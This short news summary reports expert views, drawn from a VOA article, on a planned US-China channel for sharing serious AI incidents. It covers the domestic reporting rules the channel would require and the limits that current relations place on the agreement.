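Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the channel would first require rules in each country making major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations now permit. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Domestic reporting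 rules might still be more useful than the channel, since a government can't credibly promise to slow its developers if it doesn't know what they are doing.
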